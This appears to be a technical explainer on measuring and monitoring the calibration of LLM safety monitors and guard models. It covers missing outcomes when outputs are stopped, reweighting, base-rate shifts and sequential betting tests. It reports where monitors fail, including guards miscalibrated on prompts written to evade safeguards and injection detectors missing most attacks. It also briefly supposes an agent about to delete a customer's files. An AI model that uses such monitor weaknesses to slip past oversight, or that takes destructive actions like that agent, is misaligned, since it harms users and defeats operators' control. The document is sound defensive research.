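The table is biased because the decision at token 200 used evidence that the forecast at token 50 did not. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated model and removed some of the outcomes in different ways. When the chance of losing an outcome depended only on the features the model used, the calibration plot stayed correct, although the AUROC moved from 0.84 to as low as 0.68 or as high as 0.91. When half of the positive outcomes were missing,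 the model seemed to overstate the risk.

Forecasts made at the last check before an output ends are easier to test than early ones. If an alarm depends only on the current forecast, completed outputs provide an unbiased test of these last forecasts when they fall below the alarm threshold, but no test of forecasts above it.

### Recovering the missing endings

When the monitor stops an answer, the operator can hide the rest from the user while the model finishes it on the server, and the judge can then label the hidden ending. A hospital has no equivalent, because it can't observe one patient both with and without treatment. For a single answer to a single prompt, this method assumes only that the model and its sampling settings stay the same. In a longer conversation, the user's later messages are missing, and the operator would have to simulate them. Finishing all 1,200 stopped answers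 also takes computation and leaves the operator with a store of harmful text.

It takes less compute to finish only a random share of the stopped answers and weight each by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose the operator finishes a random 100 of the 1,000 stopped answers in the first row, and 75 turn out harmful. Each counts as ten, so an estimated 750 of the stopped answers are harmful. Adding the 50 harmful answers among the completed ones gives 800 out of 2,000, or 40%, as it should. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, but would be about 7 if the operator finished only 10 answers.

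Corbin and colleagues proposed a similar method for alerts that tell doctors a laboratory test is unnecessary because its result is predictable. When doctors follow an alert, the test is not run, so the results that are easiest to predict go missing, which made the models' AUROC look up to 20% lower than it was. The researchers corrected for this by withholding a known share of alerts at random, 5% in one simulation, and weighting the resulting tests by 20. The method recovered the true AUROC, but the estimates became noisier as the share fell. A safety monitor that withheld alarms would expose users to harmful text, so hidden completion is a better way to get the random sample.

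Weighting rests on three conditions, which Keogh and van Geloven state for patients:

- **Exchangeability:** The records include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the operator selects outputs for review at random with recorded probabilities, this holds by design.
- **Positivity:** Every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A monitor that always stops outputs above a threshold violates this, and no reweighting of the completed outputs can repair it afterwards. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that positivity rarely holds under selective labels, because people never let the clearest cases through.
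- **Consistency:** The observed outcome is the one that would have occurred under the policy in question. For hidden completions, this means that the ending must be the one the user would have received.

When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated these conditions or used a wrong model for the weights, their estimates were biased. But in 58 of 64 comparisons, the bias was smaller than when they scored only the untreated patients.

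Completed outputs need sampling too, since no operator can have people label all ordinary traffic. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system for checking content quality that audits a sample of the items it automatically passes. The system logs each item's probability of being audited and weights the audited items by the inverse of that probability to estimate how much bad content it misses. It also caps extreme weights, which reduces noise but adds bias. For example, if an operator reviews one low-risk output in 1,000 and caps the weight at 100, each missed harm found in the review counts as 100 instead of 1,000.

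The audit probabilities can vary from case to case. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets them depend on anything known before the human label, including a language model's verdict. The operator can therefore have people check more of the cases where that verdict is unreliable, and use the model's verdicts on the other cases to reduce the variance.

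The third remedy is to store the prefix of each stopped output and sample rollouts from it later. Several rollouts show how risky a particular prefix was, which a single hidden ending can't. But the operator needs the model weights, system prompt, sampling settings and tool results from the day of the alarm. If the company has updated the model since then, the rollouts measure the new model's risk.

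### When an agent's actions can't be replayed

Suppose a monitor stops an agent that is about to delete a customer's files. Finishing the run out of the user's sight to check the forecast would still delete the files. A sandbox with simulated tools avoids the damage, but the check then depends on those tools returning what the real ones would have. One wrong result from a tool can change every later step. Rollouts from a stored prefix have the same problem, because the files, mailbox or website may have changed since the prefix was stored.

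Evaluators can label the action the agent attempts instead of its consequences. The run can then end at the first irreversible step, and the sandbox has to be realistic only up to that point. The monitor must also forecast the attempt rather than the consequences, because an attempt to delete files, for example, doesn't always succeed.

Another option is to ask experts what would have happened if the output had not been stopped. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment makes it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It uses ordinary measures for patients whose outcomes are certain and expert guesses for the others. Reviewers of agent runs could do the same, but a monitor whose forecasts had the same errors as the reviewers' guesses would then look well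 calibrated. It is safer to report the runs with uncertain outcomes separately, along with the range of calibration results from counting them all as harmless to counting them all as harmful.

### Detecting a change without correcting the bias

An operator who only wants to know whether calibration has changed may not need to know how the stopped outputs would have ended. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied risk scores that prompt doctors to treat patients. They show that data from untreated patients are enough to detect a change if treatment depends only on the score, or if the bias from selecting those patients stays constant over time.

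In the earlier table, 5% of the completed answers that the monitor had given a 40% chance of harm were harmful. If that figure rises to 10% next month under the same alarm rule, something has changed, even though neither figure is the true risk. But if the operator raises the alarm threshold above 75%, every answer finishes and the figure rises to 40% with no change in calibration. The operator therefore needs a new baseline after each change to the alarm rule.

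### Correcting for a new base rate

Even with complete outcomes, forecasts that were calibrated on one population can be wrong on another. Let b be the base rate in the calibration data and b′ the base rate in use. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after a score s in the calibration data are

P(harmful | s) / P(harmless | s) = [P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)] × b / (1 − b).

If harmful outputs get the same distribution of scores as before, and so do harmless ones, the ratio in square brackets stays the same. Only the last factor changes, so

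new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

Suppose a forecast of 0.80 is calibrated on a test set in which half of the cases are harmful. The odds of harm are 4 to 1. If 1% of cases are harmful in use, the odds become 4 × (1/99) = 0.040, and the probability of harm is 0.040/1.040, or about 0.04.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs, and 80 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones score 0.80. That is 8% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones. At the same rates, among 100,000 outputs with 1,000 harmful ones, 80 harmful and 1,980 harmless outputs would score 0.80, so 3.9% of the outputs with that score (80/2,060) would be harmful.

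The correction doesn't remove existing errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size. If the monitor had output 90% when the right forecast was 80%, the correction would change the 90% to 8.3% and the 80% to 3.9%. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but the corrected forecast is more than double what it should be.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, recalculated its results assuming that 8% of cases are unethical, a more realistic base rate. No model caught at least 75% of the unethical cases with at least 70% of its alarms correct. A model that caught exactly 75% could meet the 70% threshold only if it wrongly flagged no more than 2.8% of the harmless cases.

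### When the odds correction fails

The correction is exactly right if the evaluator built the test set by drawing extra harmful outputs from the same population. It can be wrong if the base rate changed because users now send different prompts. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes a change in the shares of the classes from a change in the inputs that leaves the risk for each input the same. The opening about the locked car has a 20% risk however many people ask about cars. If a monitor correctly outputs 20% for it, applying the correction when such questions become more common would make the forecast wrong.

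The formula also fails if the kinds of harm or the wording change. Suppose the test set contains blatant harm, but harm in real use is subtler, and the share of harmful outputs that score 0.80 falls from 8% to 2%. Harmless outputs still get that score 2% of the time, so a score of 0.80 carries no information. The correct forecast is then the base rate of 1%, but the formula still gives 4%. An operator can't tell from the formula which of these changes has happened. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats them as separate hypotheses to test, and warns that one failed correction doesn't prove that the risk for a given input has changed.

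Estimating the new base rate without labels is difficult for the same reason. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful outputs, 1% of harmless ones and a share f of all traffic, the implied base rate is (f − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01). But the rate for harmless outputs may differ on new traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary chats and found that they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. If the monitor flagged 2.8% of harmless traffic, the formula would imply that 2.3% of the outputs were harmful even if none were. Methods that use the whole distribution of scores have a similar weakness. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before anyone uses them to estimate the new class shares. A small random sample with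 human labels gives a more trustworthy estimate.

### Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Guard models are often less well calibrated on inputs unlike those they were trained on. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 collections of prompts and responses. The best guard for prompts, WildGuard, had an average ECE of 0.144 across seven collections. Its ECE was 0.349 on prompts written to evade safeguards, although its F1 on them was 92.8%. Guards were generally better calibrated on these adversarial inputs when they judged responses instead of prompts, which is somewhat reassuring for monitors of outputs.

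Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on those from Solar. Some of this difference may be noise, since small groups inflate the ECE, but an operator shouldn't assume that a guard stays calibrated when the monitored model changes.

Biswas fixed the thresholds of three prompt-injection detectors on one data set, then applied them to several other kinds of input. The share of attacks the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%. In every case with enough misses to measure, the missed attacks had an average score of 1% or less, so one could not tell from the scores that the inputs had become unfamiliar.

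*Temperature scaling*, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides the log-odds of every forecast by one number, the temperature, which is fitted on labeled data. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found that all six general-purpose models tested as moderators were overconfident, and that temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. However, Hu fitted and tested the temperatures on halves of the same pooled data, so the result doesn't show that a temperature will still work when the inputs change. Temperature scaling also can't correct for a new base rate, because it leaves a forecast of 50% at 50%. Dedicated guards were better calibrated in this comparison, but several missed more harm outside the categories their documentation covers.

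An operator doesn't need labels to look for unfamiliar inputs. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui et al., 2026) compares the monitored model's activations on recent attack prompts with its activations on known types of attack, and raises an alarm if no known type fits. The paper's two detectors recognized 65% and 46% of new types. An alarm is a reason to collect fresh labels, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are miscalibrated, since they can remain calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. They can also fail on familiar ones.

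### Changes to the model, its settings or the judge

Calibration can also fail because the conditional risk itself has changed. A new model version may refuse more often after the same prefix. Changing the temperature also shifts the risk, as it did for the locked-car opening.

A new judge can change the measured rate of harm even if the outputs stay the same. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a rise in the judge's false positive rate from 1% to 3% roughly doubles the measured rate, and the monitor then seems to underestimate the risk. The operator can measure the effect of a new judge by having the old and new judges label the same outputs for a while. To measure the effect of a new model, the operator can run the old and new models on a fixed set of prompts and use one judge for both. Both comparisons require logs that record the versions and settings behind every forecast and label.

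### A betting test for a stream of outputs

Operators usually check calibration repeatedly as labels arrive. If an analyst runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on all the data so far after each of 20 equal batches, a calibrated monitor has about a 25% chance of failing at least once. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) add that waiting for a planned end date can miss errors, because a forecast that is too high for half a year and too low for the other half may look fine over the whole year.

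Their solution uses *e-values*, which are never negative and, if the forecasts are calibrated, average at most 1. Each step here is a new output, with one forecast at a fixed position, such as token 50, and one outcome, whereas the likelihood ratio M in the discussion of alarms was updated at each token of a single output.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel's tests cover forecasts of quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give an e-value that works like a bet. Someone who doubts the monitor chooses an alternative probability q before seeing the outcome. If the monitor's forecast is p, the doubter's money is multiplied by q/p after a harmful output and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a harmless one. If p is correct, the average factor is

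p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1,

so the doubter can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to $20, however often the analyst looks.

Suppose the doubter thinks the true odds of harm are always twice the monitor's. Then q = 2p/(1 + p), and the factor is 2/(1 + p) for a harmful output and 1/(1 + p) for a harmless one.

| Output | Forecast at token 50 | Outcome | Factor | Money after the bet |
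|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Harmful | 1.67 | $1.67 |
| 2 | 10% | Harmless | 0.91 | $1.52 |
| 3 | 40% | Harmful | 1.43 | $2.16 |
| 4 | 5% | Harmless | 0.95 | $2.06 |
| 5 | 20% | Harmful | 1.67 | $3.44 |
| 6 | 40% | Harmless | 0.71 | $2.45 |

After six outputs, the evidence against the monitor is weak. If the doubter is right, the doubter needs about 60 outputs to reach $20 when every forecast is 20%, about 800 when every forecast is 1%, and about 7,800 when every forecast is 0.1%. In each of the last two cases, about 16 of the outputs are harmful, so the number of harmful outputs again matters most.

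This bet loses money if the monitor overstates the risk. The doubter can bet 50 cents on each direction, because an average of e-values is still an e-value. Henzi and colleagues instead learn q from earlier outcomes with isotonic regression. They applied their test to forecasts of credit card defaults in Taiwan and found clear evidence of miscalibration. The standard test, which sorts forecasts into bins, gave p-values from 0 to 0.91 for one set of forecasts, depending on how the bins were chosen. The betting test has lower power, so it needs more data to detect the same error.

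A long calibrated period also makes the test slower to detect later miscalibration. After 100 outputs with correct forecasts of 20%, $1 has typically shrunk to about 1 cent. If the true odds then double, reaching $20 takes about 150 outputs, compared with 60 when starting from $1. It therefore makes sense to restart with $1 whenever the company releases a new model version. The 5% limit on false alarms then applies to each version separately.

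### Comparing two monitors over time

A betting test can reject a monitor that is still the best available. To choose between two monitors, an operator can score both on the same outputs and apply Choe and Ramdas's *confidence sequence* to the difference in Brier scores. This method computes an interval after each output, and with 95% probability every interval contains the true average difference up to that point. The operator can end the comparison as soon as an interval excludes zero. The method doesn't assume that the traffic or the monitors stay the same.

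The interval describes the average score difference so far. If a new monitor's Brier score is 0.01 better than the old monitor's for 5,000 outputs and then 0.01 worse for the next 5,000, the average difference is zero, although the old monitor is now the better choice. Choe and Ramdas contrast their approach with tests of a stricter hypothesis, that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step. Rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the forecaster was worse at some point, which is rarely enough to justify replacing a monitor.

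The comparison also requires knowing how the stopped outputs would have ended. On the completed answers alone, a constant forecast of 1% would beat the calibrated monitor in the earlier table. If the operator reviews stopped and completed outputs at different rates, each score must be weighted by the inverse of that output's chance of being reviewed. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) shows how to combine such weights with guarantees that hold at every moment. Large weights require smaller bets or wider intervals.

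### Late labels and repeated prefixes

Labels may arrive days after the forecasts, and harmful outputs are often labeled first because users report them. If the analyst settles each bet as soon as its label arrives, the early results include too large a share of harmful outputs, and a calibrated monitor seems to understate the risk. The analyst should settle the bets in the order the model wrote the outputs, and choose each q using only labels from earlier outputs.

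All prefixes of one output share an outcome, so the analyst should not treat them as separate bets. Suppose a monitor correctly forecasts a 20% chance of harm at ten positions in an output that turns out harmful. If the analyst multiplied the ten factors of 1.67, $1 would become $165, and the analyst would reject the monitor on the evidence of one output. This would happen for a fifth of outputs with these forecasts. The analyst can instead choose one position in advance, or keep a separate account for each position and average the accounts.

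Several outputs for the same user can cause a similar problem. If someone sends one dangerous request 50 times, the outcomes are related, but a monitor that reads each output in isolation can't account for the earlier ones. The betting test may then reject a monitor whose forecasts are calibrated across users. Sampling one output per user avoids this.
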